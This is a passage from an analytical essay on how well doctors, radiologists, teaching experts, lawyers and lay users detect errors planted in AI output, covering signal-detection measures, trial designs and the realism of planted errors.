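Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared two common ways to avoid this. One changes only rates of 0 or 100 per cent, by half a case, so ten sound forecasts with no false alarms give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The other, the log-linear rule, always adds half a case each to the hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances. In Hautus's simulations, the log-linear rule usually came closer to the true d′ and only underestimated it, while the first rule could err in either direction.

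Neither correction makes a very short test reliable. In the last experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each participant judged two wrong and two right answers with each display. Someone who judged all four correctly would have a d′ of 1.35 under the first correction and 1.93 under the log-linear rule. The choice of correction would determine whether this person seemed clearly worse than reviewer B or about as good.

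Studies with a handful of errors per person therefore can't rank individuals, but they can describe a group. If 50 analysts each judge two leaky and two sound forecasts, the experimenter has 100 verdicts of each kind. Pooling these verdicts tends to understate ability when people have different thresholds for reporting an error. Suppose one analyst catches 60 per cent of errors with 5 per cent false alarms and another catches 95 per cent with 40 per cent. Both have a d′ of 1.90, but their combined rates of 77.5 and 22.5 per cent give a d′ of 1.51. A statistical model that estimates each person's threshold and the group's average sensitivity can reduce this problem.

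More participants can't make up for too few errors either. If all 50 analysts judge the same two leaks, the experimenter learns little about leaks in general. It is better to give each analyst a different selection from the 40 forecasts, so the result covers all 40 even though nobody judges more than four.

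## How many planted errors do professionals catch in their own field?

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses, in replies to patients and in suggested readings of mammograms. Depending on the experiment, a doctor could catch an error by diagnosing the patient correctly, rewriting the reply or choosing a different category for the mammogram.

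### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

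ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle, clinically significant and identifiable by trained doctors. It doesn't record whether anyone warned the doctors in the trial about them.

The main score covered a doctor's whole line of reasoning. Under the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors would list three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, choose one, and propose up to three next steps. The best final diagnosis would earn two points, no more than a single well-chosen next step, so a doctor who adopted ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis could still score quite well.

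Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses was about 29 points on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors. If the errors had no effect on those doctors, they lowered accuracy by about 41 points among the doctors who consulted it.

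Even so, 41 per cent is not the share of errors that doctors missed, because the trial had no group without ChatGPT. The gap therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Some doctors might have got a case wrong alone but right with ChatGPT's help. If they received flawed advice and got the case wrong, they widened the gap even though they would not have reached the right answer on their own. Other doctors may have settled on a diagnosis before looking at the recommendation, and they could score full marks without judging it.

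A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar set-up with 72 doctors trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors, but both groups received them. One group also saw cues about the AI's accuracy, which raised its scores by 7.6 points. Because neither group received error-free advice, the trial can't show how much the errors lowered scores.

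### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) looked at what happened to the AI's own text. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes, they asked 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

- A medication name had a typo.
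- The advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- The reply overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The reply blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms, which pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. Only five flagged the problem with the reply about the child, and only one corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use.

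Here a miss means that the error was still in the message when the doctor sent it. Between seven and nine doctors sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 left each error in, so at least four doctors per draft must have edited something else but still sent the error. An employer who treated edits as a sign of careful checking would have counted those doctors as careful.

False alarms are hard to define in a task like this, because a doctor who edits one of the other 14 drafts, which had no planted errors, may only want a warmer tone. To count false alarms, the researchers would have to ask the doctors which drafts they thought were medically wrong, or have specialists look for edits that made a sound reply worse.

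The errors also included both wrong statements and missing warnings, which might take different skills to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI systems that compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The systems scored a note with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79 to 94 per cent of the time, but did so for a note with a missing fact only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, where 50 is chance. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and suggest that the weakness is typical of machines.

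Four errors are too few to establish that. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, none of the 20 professionals noticed that a notebook omitted the fact that its correlations were close to zero. Omissions are also hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

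### Mammograms and experience

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

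| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

We can roughly estimate false alarms from these figures, because a radiologist who chose a wrong category when the suggestion was right must have rejected that suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists rejected 20.3 per cent of the right suggestions and corrected 19.8 per cent of the wrong ones. If we treat these as false alarms and hits, their d′ was about zero. Very experienced radiologists corrected far more of the wrong suggestions (45.5 per cent) but rejected almost as many of the right ones (17.7 per cent), which gives a d′ of about 0.8.

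The real catch rates are probably somewhat higher, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion but then pick another wrong category, which counts here as a miss. As in Qazi's trial, radiologists given a wrong suggestion also lost the help a right one would have given.

Doctors can follow bad advice from people too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate under either label. The drop among the radiologists may therefore have little to do with AI.

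### Experts who disagreed with an AI's ratings

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. They recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan. These experts watched 12 videos and rated them before seeing the AI's ratings and reasons. They then scored how far they agreed with each AI rating, also from 1 to 5, and could revise their own.

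Dong and colleagues changed 34 of the AI's ratings by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its ratings, but did not mention that any had been altered. They then discarded eight of the altered ratings because an expert could not have settled them from the video alone or because the experts disagreed too much. Of the remaining 26, nine were too generous and 17 too harsh. They compared these with 80 unaltered ratings that were within one point of a reference rating.

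The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the correct ratings. The area under the ROC curve was 0.77, which means that a randomly chosen response to a planted error would show lower agreement than a randomly chosen response to a correct rating 77 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

Dong and colleagues counted an agreement score of 1 or 2 as a catch. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of the correct ratings. Their d′ is about 1.13, almost the same as that of reviewer A in the forecast example, who caught 80 per cent of errors with a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent. The experts caught a much smaller share because they were less willing to object.

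| Difference between the planted rating and the AI's own | Errors caught | d′ with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

Error size may not be the only reason for this rise. A four-point difference is possible only if the AI's original rating was at one end of the scale. For example, a video that never asks its viewers a question might get full marks for its questions. That is easier for an expert to check than whether a video's pacing deserves a 2 or a 4. The table also divides only 26 errors into three groups, so a few unusually easy ones could change the pattern.

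The design also made detection easier because all the experts had already rated the video. They could object to a planted 5 just because they had given a 2 themselves, whereas an analyst who receives a finished forecast usually has no forecast of their own to compare it with. The altered ratings also came with the AI's written reasons, which could have revealed some errors if they still supported the original rating.

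Some of the misses and false alarms may be differences of opinion rather than mistakes, because the experts did not agree closely with one another before they saw the AI's ratings. One researcher also set the reference ratings after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, but the area under the curve stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 when Dong and colleagues set them in four other ways.

The experts' field was teaching, and they did not always know the subject of a video. One video on meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly placed the copying of DNA in a stage called prophase I, when it happens earlier. The AI flagged this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that required knowledge of the subject, so the 44 per cent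 doesn't measure how often the experts would have caught such errors.

### When leaving a rating alone is the right response

After seeing the AI's ratings, the experts revised 21 per cent of their own where the AI's rating was a planted error and 17 per cent where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a problem but did not always revise their rating.

Experts often had no reason to change their own rating after seeing a planted error. Suppose an expert fairly gives a video a 2 for pacing, then sees a planted 5 from the AI. The expert should disagree with the AI and keep the 2. Experts revised about 65 of the 312 ratings for which they saw a planted error. About 11 of those revisions (17 per cent), or under 4 per cent of all 312 ratings, moved towards the planted rating and away from the reference.

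Reluctance to revise is more of a problem when the AI is right. Where Dong and colleagues had not altered the AI's ratings, the experts were off by an average of 0.87 points before seeing them and 0.73 points afterwards. Some experts must have kept a poor rating after seeing a better one. How much the AI's ratings can help is uncertain, though, because the reference ratings drew on the AI's comments. When the reference comes from the experts' own ratings alone, the gain shrinks from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10.

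The revisions were also oddly concentrated. For 81 per cent of the correct AI ratings, no expert changed anything, so all the revisions must have fallen on the other 15 or so of the 80, where the experts changed roughly nine in ten ratings. Twelve people working independently would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the overall revision rate may be a poor guide to how an individual expert decides. Dong and colleagues have released the ratings, so other researchers could check whether the experts who objected to a planted error then gave a sound rating of their own.

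The result of doing nothing matters as much as how often people act. In the video experiment, an expert who did nothing kept their own rating, so reluctance to make changes protected them from the AI's mistakes. In Biro's simulation, a doctor who did nothing sent the AI's draft, so the same reluctance would expose the patient to any mistakes in it.

People may also point out more problems without fixing more of them. *CARE* (2026) presents a system that flags possible errors in AI-written medical summaries. Three clinicians highlighted important sentences that a summary had left out, then edited the summary. They highlighted about half of the omissions without flags and about 10 percentage points more with them, though this gain was not statistically significant. GPT-5 then checked 70 of the edited summaries and found that editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 points whether or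 not the clinicians had seen flags. This is only a hint, because the clinicians were co-authors, the omissions were not planted, and no clinician scored the edited summaries.

### No comparable test of lawyers

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations. But there appears to be no published experiment in which practising lawyers had to find errors planted in AI-written legal work. The trials with law students counted the invented cases left in finished memos, so they couldn't show what share the students had caught.

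*Law or Flaw* (Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek, 2026) tested comprehension, although it describes the experiment as human review of AI-generated legal material. Criminal justice undergraduates read either an excerpt from a real court decision or an AI summary of it, assigned at random, and both groups answered the same questions. Students who read the summary could not answer correctly or fully, because it had lost some of the decision's detail and depth.

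This result shows that the summary was a poor substitute for the excerpt, but not whether the students could have recognised that. Those who read the summary didn't have the decision to compare it with, and no one asked them to judge it. An experiment on checking could give students both texts, make some of the summaries accurate, and ask which ones misstate or omit something important.

In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), 75 lawyers and law students rated the correctness and language of documents labelled as the work of a person or an AI. This design can reveal a prejudice for or against AI, but a lawyer without one may still overlook a false citation.

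People can know that AI errors are dangerous and still be unable to spot them. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three AI systems on 60 Indian contract law cases. The share of confident wrong answers ranged from 6.7 per cent for ChatGPT to 31.7 per cent for Meta AI, which often applied rules that Parliament had since changed. Of the students surveyed, 81.6 per cent knew that citing invented cases in an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings, and 71.1 per cent had no formal training in the ethical use of AI. The paper does not report how many of the confident wrong answers the students would have recognised.

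Material for a proper test of professionals already exists. Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, planting citation errors based on the kinds found in real filings, and used it to test AI models. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4 per cent of the errors. Its F1 score was 55 per cent, so if both figures cover the same excerpts, only about 41 per cent of its flags were right.

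Researchers could give lawyers the same excerpts but let only some of them use a commercial legal database. Without it, even a lawyer who knows the law well may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar case exists.

### One catch, four definitions

The four main experiments with planted errors differ in almost everything that could affect a detection rate.

| | Share of items with a planted error | What counted as a catch | Caught | False alarms |
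|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 | No direct count, only a comparison of diagnoses | Not measured | Not measured |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 | The error was gone from the message sent | About a third | Not defined |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones | The right category despite a wrong suggestion | 20 to 46%, depending on experience | 18 to 20% |
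| Dong and colleagues | 34 of 120, 26 of them scored | Agreement of 1 or 2 out of 5 | 44% | 10% |

In Dong's experiment, the share of planted errors that experts caught nearly doubled when the errors grew from two points to four, with the same experts and the same videos. Among the radiologists, the share more than doubled from the least to the most experienced. The average of the "caught" column, about a third, therefore mostly reflects which errors the researchers planted and whom they recruited.

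The same behaviour can count as a catch in one experiment and a miss in another. By Biro and colleagues' definition, a doctor who notices a misspelt drug name but sends the message anyway, assuming the patient will understand, has missed the error. That doctor could have recorded a hit if the study had asked for agreement with each draft, as Dong and colleagues did with ratings. A doctor who ignores every draft and writes all the replies from scratch might remove all four errors without judging any of the drafts. With Dong's method, someone who rejected every AI rating would record a false alarm on each correct one.

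## Do people miss errors because they do not check or because they cannot tell?

Doctors in Biro's simulation could miss errors for different reasons. A doctor who sent the draft with a misspelt medication name had probably not read it closely. A doctor who sent the draft with outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination may have read every word without knowing that the advice had changed. More time might help the first doctor, but it would help the second only if they thought to look up the advice.

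An experimenter can separate effort from ability by comparing ordinary work with work under conditions that favour checking. Suppose 100 analysts receive AI-written sales forecasts, some leaky and some sound. Half, chosen at random, hear only that the head of sales needs the forecasts by the end of the day. The others hear that some forecasts contain errors, have as much time as they want and earn money for each correct verdict. The first group catches 30 per cent of the leaks and the second catches 70 per cent.

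In ordinary work, the analysts miss 70 of every 100 leaks. They would catch about 40 of those if someone told them to look and gave them time and a reward. The other 30 are closer to a limit of ability, because analysts missed them even under those conditions.

The experimenter also needs the false-alarm rate to interpret the rise from 30 to 70 per cent. Suppose the first group sends back 5 per cent of the sound forecasts, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. If the second group also sends back 5 per cent, its d′ is about 2.2, and closer checking has made the analysts much better at separating leaky forecasts from sound ones. If it sends back 28 per cent, its d′ is still about 1.1, and the instruction has only made the analysts more willing to send forecasts back.

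Even with few false alarms, the 70 per cent reflects more than ability. It may overstate how well analysts catch errors in ordinary work, because the experimenter has told them to be suspicious, and suspecting a mistake is often the hardest step. It may also understate their ability, because some will tire after the tenth forecast or decide that the reward isn't worth another hour, and others may know what a leak looks like but have only a slide without the code.

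The two groups also differ in their instructions, time and reward all at once. If a firm wants to know whether to extend its deadlines or pay for accuracy, the experimenter has to vary each of these separately.

### People who tried and still deferred to the machine

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested part of this design. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, they gave participants feedback after each item and cash for correct answers. Both made people less likely to follow faulty AI, but people still sometimes did.

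A cash reward gives people a reason to try harder but no information about the AI. Feedback gives them a reason to try harder and also shows them that the AI has been wrong, so an improvement after feedback could come from new information as well as from effort. If people still defer to the AI when offered a reward, they don't necessarily lack the ability to spot its errors, since a larger reward might have reduced their deference further.

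Scientific American also describes a simulation of drone warfare by Colin Holbrook, Alan Wagner and colleagues. Participants classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Their first answers were mostly accurate, but they changed their minds most of the time when the robot disagreed. Holbrook believes they took the task seriously.

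These participants could often identify the right answer and appear to have made an effort, but they gave up correct judgements because a machine contradicted them, or perhaps because they had not been sure to begin with. An experimenter who recorded only the final answers could easily mistake this deference for a lack of ability. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by asking for a judgement before showing the AI's advice, as Dong and colleagues did with their teaching experts.

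### Questions about an AI's plan

If people miss errors because they accept AI output too quickly, making them stop and think should help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people in the UK and the US, recruited online. The participants reviewed plans that GPT-4o had made for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them. After a warm-up, they saw one plan without a planted error and three with one each:

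- For an analysis of product reviews, the plan contained an incorrect step.
- For a rewrite of council meeting minutes, it left out an essential step.
- For a summary of a news article, it included irrelevant steps.

The draft repeated each error in the plan, so people couldn't find the errors by comparing the two. But they had the source text, and they could earn a bonus for good feedback on the AI's work.

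Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to answer questions about the AI's plan, an interruption researchers call a cognitive forcing function. One group picked at least one step and inferred the assumptions behind it. Another group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

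Ghosh and colleagues then read the participants' written feedback and counted it as overreliance if someone accepted a plan or draft that contained an error. Overreliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that answered the what-if question. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, and the reported statistics imply it was at most about 20 percentage points. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't establish that either exercise is better than a "Proceed" button.

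Even the significant difference is less certain than it looks. The test treated each person's verdicts on three flawed plans as if they came from three different people. Also, only 45 people in the assumptions group finished the experiment, against 60 in the control group. The researchers assigned people to the groups in turn and attribute the unequal sizes to dropout, so the assumptions group must have lost at least about a quarter of its members. If the least patient people left, the rest would look like better checkers.

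A second analysis, which accounted for differences between people and tasks, is harder to interpret. The table shows its estimates of how often each group correctly judged whether the AI's work contained an error.

| Exercise | Estimated accuracy | Rank in the raw results |
|---|---|---|
| Look for assumptions | 33% | 1st |
| Both exercises | 42% | 2nd |
| None | 52% | 3rd |
| What-if question | 58% | 4th |

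The second analysis ranks the groups in the reverse order of the raw results, although the paper describes the two as consistent. It also reverses the tasks, so that people seem to do better on flawed work than on sound work. This may be because the analysis counted wrong verdicts as right and right verdicts as wrong, in which case the true estimates would be 67 per cent for the assumptions group and 48 per cent for the control group. The paper also gives two very different significance levels for this comparison (*p* = 0.002 and *p* = 0.33). Until someone resolves these contradictions, the results are weak support for the assumptions exercise.

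Interviews with 12 other people show more clearly what the exercises changed. Some had mostly read the draft and ignored the plan. The exercises made them inspect steps they had skipped and often go back to the source text. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, this person returned to one step and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source. The participant already knew enough to notice this but hadn't looked until prompted.

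The assumptions exercise may have given people clues as well as a reason to check, though. GPT-4o wrote its multiple-choice answers, which described the assumptions behind each step, so an answer could point to an error that the participant would not have thought of alone. The what-if questions used a fixed template and gave no such clues. If the assumptions exercise does work better, the clues may be the reason.

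Participants rated the combination of both exercises as more helpful than either exercise alone, even though the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

### Arguments for and against

Another way to discourage quick acceptance is to stop recommending a single answer. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this on reports of illegal social media posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and users must explain why they think it is illegal.

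The 450 participants lived in Germany, spoke fluent English and came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. They were not recruited as lawyers, so the results concern ordinary users. Each participant saw 12 posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law. The illegal posts involved banned symbols, incitement to crime, hate speech or drug sales. Participants had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post violated, and could earn a bonus for correct choices and good explanations.

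One group of 150 worked without AI. A second group saw one highlighted provision with a short reason for it. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| | One highlighted answer | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
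| Correct choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point gain when the AI was wrong is large, and it did not come from people rejecting everything the AI suggested. If we count wrong choices made when the AI was right as false alarms, as with the radiologists, d′ rises from about 1.0 to about 1.6. The accuracy tests compared only the two AI groups, so they don't show whether either group did better than people without AI.

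Much of the gain may have come from the lack of a highlighted answer, which meant that people had to choose for themselves, rather than from the evidence in the arguments. When the AI was wrong, that evidence was misleading. The researchers gave the wrong provision the strongest supporting arguments, while many of the other provisions came with weak arguments or placeholder text. People still chose correctly more often than those who saw only the wrong answer and a reason for it. A version that gave arguments for and against but still highlighted one answer could show how much the arguments contributed.

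The arguments helped most when the wrong provision was close to the right one, such as incitement instead of hate speech. They helped less when the wrong provision was unrelated to the post, because people who saw one highlighted answer already handled those errors better.

Choosing the right provision more often didn't make people better at justifying their choice. Two trained coders rated the three groups' explanations about equally. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that the form may have narrowed the differences, because it made everyone work through the legal elements of the offence. Still, the result gives little reason to think the arguments taught people the law.

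Whether such an interface is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. By the table's percentages, the 28 points gained on wrong answers outweigh the 4.7 points lost on right ones only if the AI errs in more than about one case in seven. That threshold is rough because the 4.7-point loss could be due to chance.

### Warnings that work for one task

Researchers at Boston University tested whether warnings would make students check ChatGPT's work. They told students that it tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them related tasks to do with it. Scientific American reports that students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify the AI's work on that task. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked the AI's work on that task.

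Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics. Others said the time limit, which imitated a real deadline, made them check less often. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, concluded that "awareness alone isn't enough".

These explanations concern trust and time, but ability may also have mattered. A student can check a summary by opening the source, while checking a difficult calculation may mean solving the problem again. Students who doubt that they could solve it have little reason to try. In Huang and colleagues' model, too, the benefit of checking depends on how likely the worker is to detect an error. Low ability can therefore lead to low effort, so an experimenter who sees that people didn't check can't conclude that they could have found the error.

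The experiment's reported outcome is how often students checked, not how many errors they found. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. The distinction is useful because a warning can make people more sceptical without changing how much they rely on what they read.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which participants read a misleading article written by AI. A warning beforehand that discredited AI as a source lowered their general trust in information from AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A short disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the article's specific claims, which told participants what was wrong with it, did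 reduce its influence.

### What people say about their own checking

Surveys suggest that most people know AI makes mistakes and believe they check for them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time.

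People said they checked the AI's answers mainly because they cared about accuracy. Some brought this up before the survey mentioned mistakes, including one who was "excited but cautious" and still felt a need to verify results. People often checked by comparing the AI's answer with other sources online. Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey by Lee and colleagues, in which knowledge workers said they consulted sources to ensure quality but that lack of time limited how critically they could think.

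Respondents disliked general warnings that AI can make mistakes and preferred advice to check the results. That fits the experiments with warnings, but the message people prefer may not be the one that helps them find more errors.

Students describe a similar mix of methods in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026). Some rely on intuition, while others consult outside sources or ask the AI again. Asking again takes some effort, but the same system may repeat its mistake. Some students believe that AI searches a database and invents an answer when it finds nothing. Someone who believes this might not suspect an answer about a well-known subject, because they would expect the database to cover it.

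People can catch an invented court case or out-of-date vaccination advice by looking it up online, but they can't catch data leakage in a retailer's forecast that way, because no website gives the forecast's true error.

The students in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* felt that evaluating AI output was harder to improve at than other AI skills. The study analysed 313 questionnaires from university students in China and interviews with 18 of them. Some interviewees adapted their checks to the task, while others admitted skipping the reasoning or said that part of their improvement came from the AI getting better. Students reported academic gains more often for assignments, where they could use AI, than for examinations.

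These answers suggest that skill in using AI can grow faster than the ability to judge its output, but they can't establish it, because the students assessed their own progress in hindsight and nobody tested them. Students may also notice gains in speed more easily than gains in judgement, since they can't remember errors they never recognised.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The same missed leak can call for different remedies.

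| Why the analyst missed the leak | What could help | What would probably not help |
|---|---|---|
| Skimmed the report before a meeting | More time, a reward for accuracy, or a question to answer before sending it | A course in statistics |
| Read the report carefully but did not have the code | The code, or a list of the weeks used for fitting and testing | A larger reward |
| Saw the overlap in the code but thought it harmless | Learning why a model needs a separate test | A warning that AI makes mistakes |

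Warnings, rewards, deadlines and questions about a plan mainly affect how much effort people make. They can help people use knowledge they already have, as with the students who checked more summaries after a warning. Removing a highlighted answer has a similar effect, because people can no longer finish by accepting it. But if people can't tell good output from bad, pushing them to object more will mostly produce false alarms.

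Other remedies provide evidence, but the person still has to recognise what it means. A correction identifies a false claim, a legal database shows whether a case exists, and a diagram of an agent's steps can reveal that a file went to the wrong place. An AI's arguments for and against an answer can mislead, because an AI that is wrong about the answer may be wrong about the arguments too.

Subject knowledge is hardest to replace where no simple check exists. Osano argues that overseeing AI takes little competence when there is a simple check, but nearly as much as doing the work when there isn't. For example, a student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but can't use it may be unable to tell whether an AI's proof uses it correctly. Students have to learn the mathematics somehow, though Osano does not claim that writing proofs unaided is the only way to learn to judge them.

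Adding two more groups of analysts to the experiment could show which remedy a group needs. One would get the same instructions, time and rewards as the second group, plus the lines of code that choose the weeks for fitting and testing. The other would get all of that and a short lesson on leakage. If the catch rate rose from 70 to 90 per cent with the code alone, most of the remaining misses were due to missing evidence. If it stayed near 70 per cent with the code alone and rose only with the lesson, the analysts had not known how to recognise a leak.

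## Do results on planted errors carry over to the errors AI makes at work?

Suppose analysts catch 80 per cent of the errors planted in a set of test forecasts. Their employer wants to know what share they would catch in its AI agent's ordinary forecasts, which could be very different. The agent may make different kinds of errors from those in the test, or make errors less often. The analysts may also have checked more carefully than usual because they knew they were in a study.

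### The mix of errors

Suppose the test contained arithmetic errors, such as a wrong total, and conceptual errors, such as leakage. The analysts caught 90 per cent of the arithmetic errors and 40 per cent of the conceptual ones. The table shows what happens if the agent's own errors have the opposite mix.

| | Arithmetic errors caught | Conceptual errors caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
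| In the test | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |
| At work | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50% |

The experimenter can deal with this by reporting a catch rate for each type of error, so that an employer can weight the rates by the mix of errors in its own work. To learn that mix, the employer needs specialists to examine a random sample of the agent's forecasts. Counting only the errors that analysts catch would understate the share of errors that are hard to spot. In the second row of the table, conceptual errors make up 80 per cent of all errors but only 64 per cent of those the analysts caught.

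Catch rates can differ even more than this. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report testing a GPT-5 agent on planted citation errors. It found every invented case, 97.1 per cent of mismatched case names, 84 per cent of misrepresented rulings and 82.6 per cent of altered quotations. But it found only 18.2 per cent of wrong page numbers, because free legal databases often lack the official page numbers.

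An automatic checker like this also changes the mix of errors that reach the people who review its results. If a law firm's drafts contained equal numbers of all five types of error and the agent removed every error it found, wrong page numbers would make up about 70 per cent of those left. A test with equal numbers of each type would then be a poor guide to how many of the remaining errors the firm's lawyers would catch.

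### How realistic planted errors are

Two errors of the same type can differ in how hard they are to spot. Software engineers have studied this problem because they use artificial faults to judge automated tests. A tool makes small changes to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and the engineers count how many changes their tests detect.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. For each fault, they took a test that exposed it and checked whether adding this test to the others caught more artificial faults. It did for 73 per cent of the real faults, so artificial faults were a reasonable substitute for most of them. Just and colleagues thought better tools could imitate 32 of the other 95, but saw no obvious way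 to imitate the remaining 63.

These results concern automatic tests and not people, but people could also miss kinds of error that nobody thought of planting.

Errors that people plant by hand can also be harder to find than real ones. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared a European Space Agency program that had 38 real faults with seven small programs in which engineers had planted faults. On average, 14 per cent of the available tests exposed a given real fault, against 3.5 per cent for a planted one. This is partly because the engineers had discarded 38 per cent of their original faults as too easy to find and 18 per cent as too hard. Only one program had real faults, and it was much larger than the others, so differences between the programs may also have contributed.

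In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found a similar difference between inserted and natural bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They asked paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average than natural bugs that a contractor had already caught.

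This doesn't show that planted bugs are generally harder than natural ones. The contractors tried to keep only planted bugs the critic could miss, while the natural set left out every bug the first contractor had overlooked. The models in this experiment are long out of date, but any comparison with errors someone has already caught will have the same bias.

AI systems may also make different mistakes from the ones experimenters know from human work. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) reports that bugs in AI-written code generally differed from those people make. Software practitioners found most of them easy to diagnose and fix, but misinterpreted requests and failures on unusual inputs were harder to fix and more like human mistakes.

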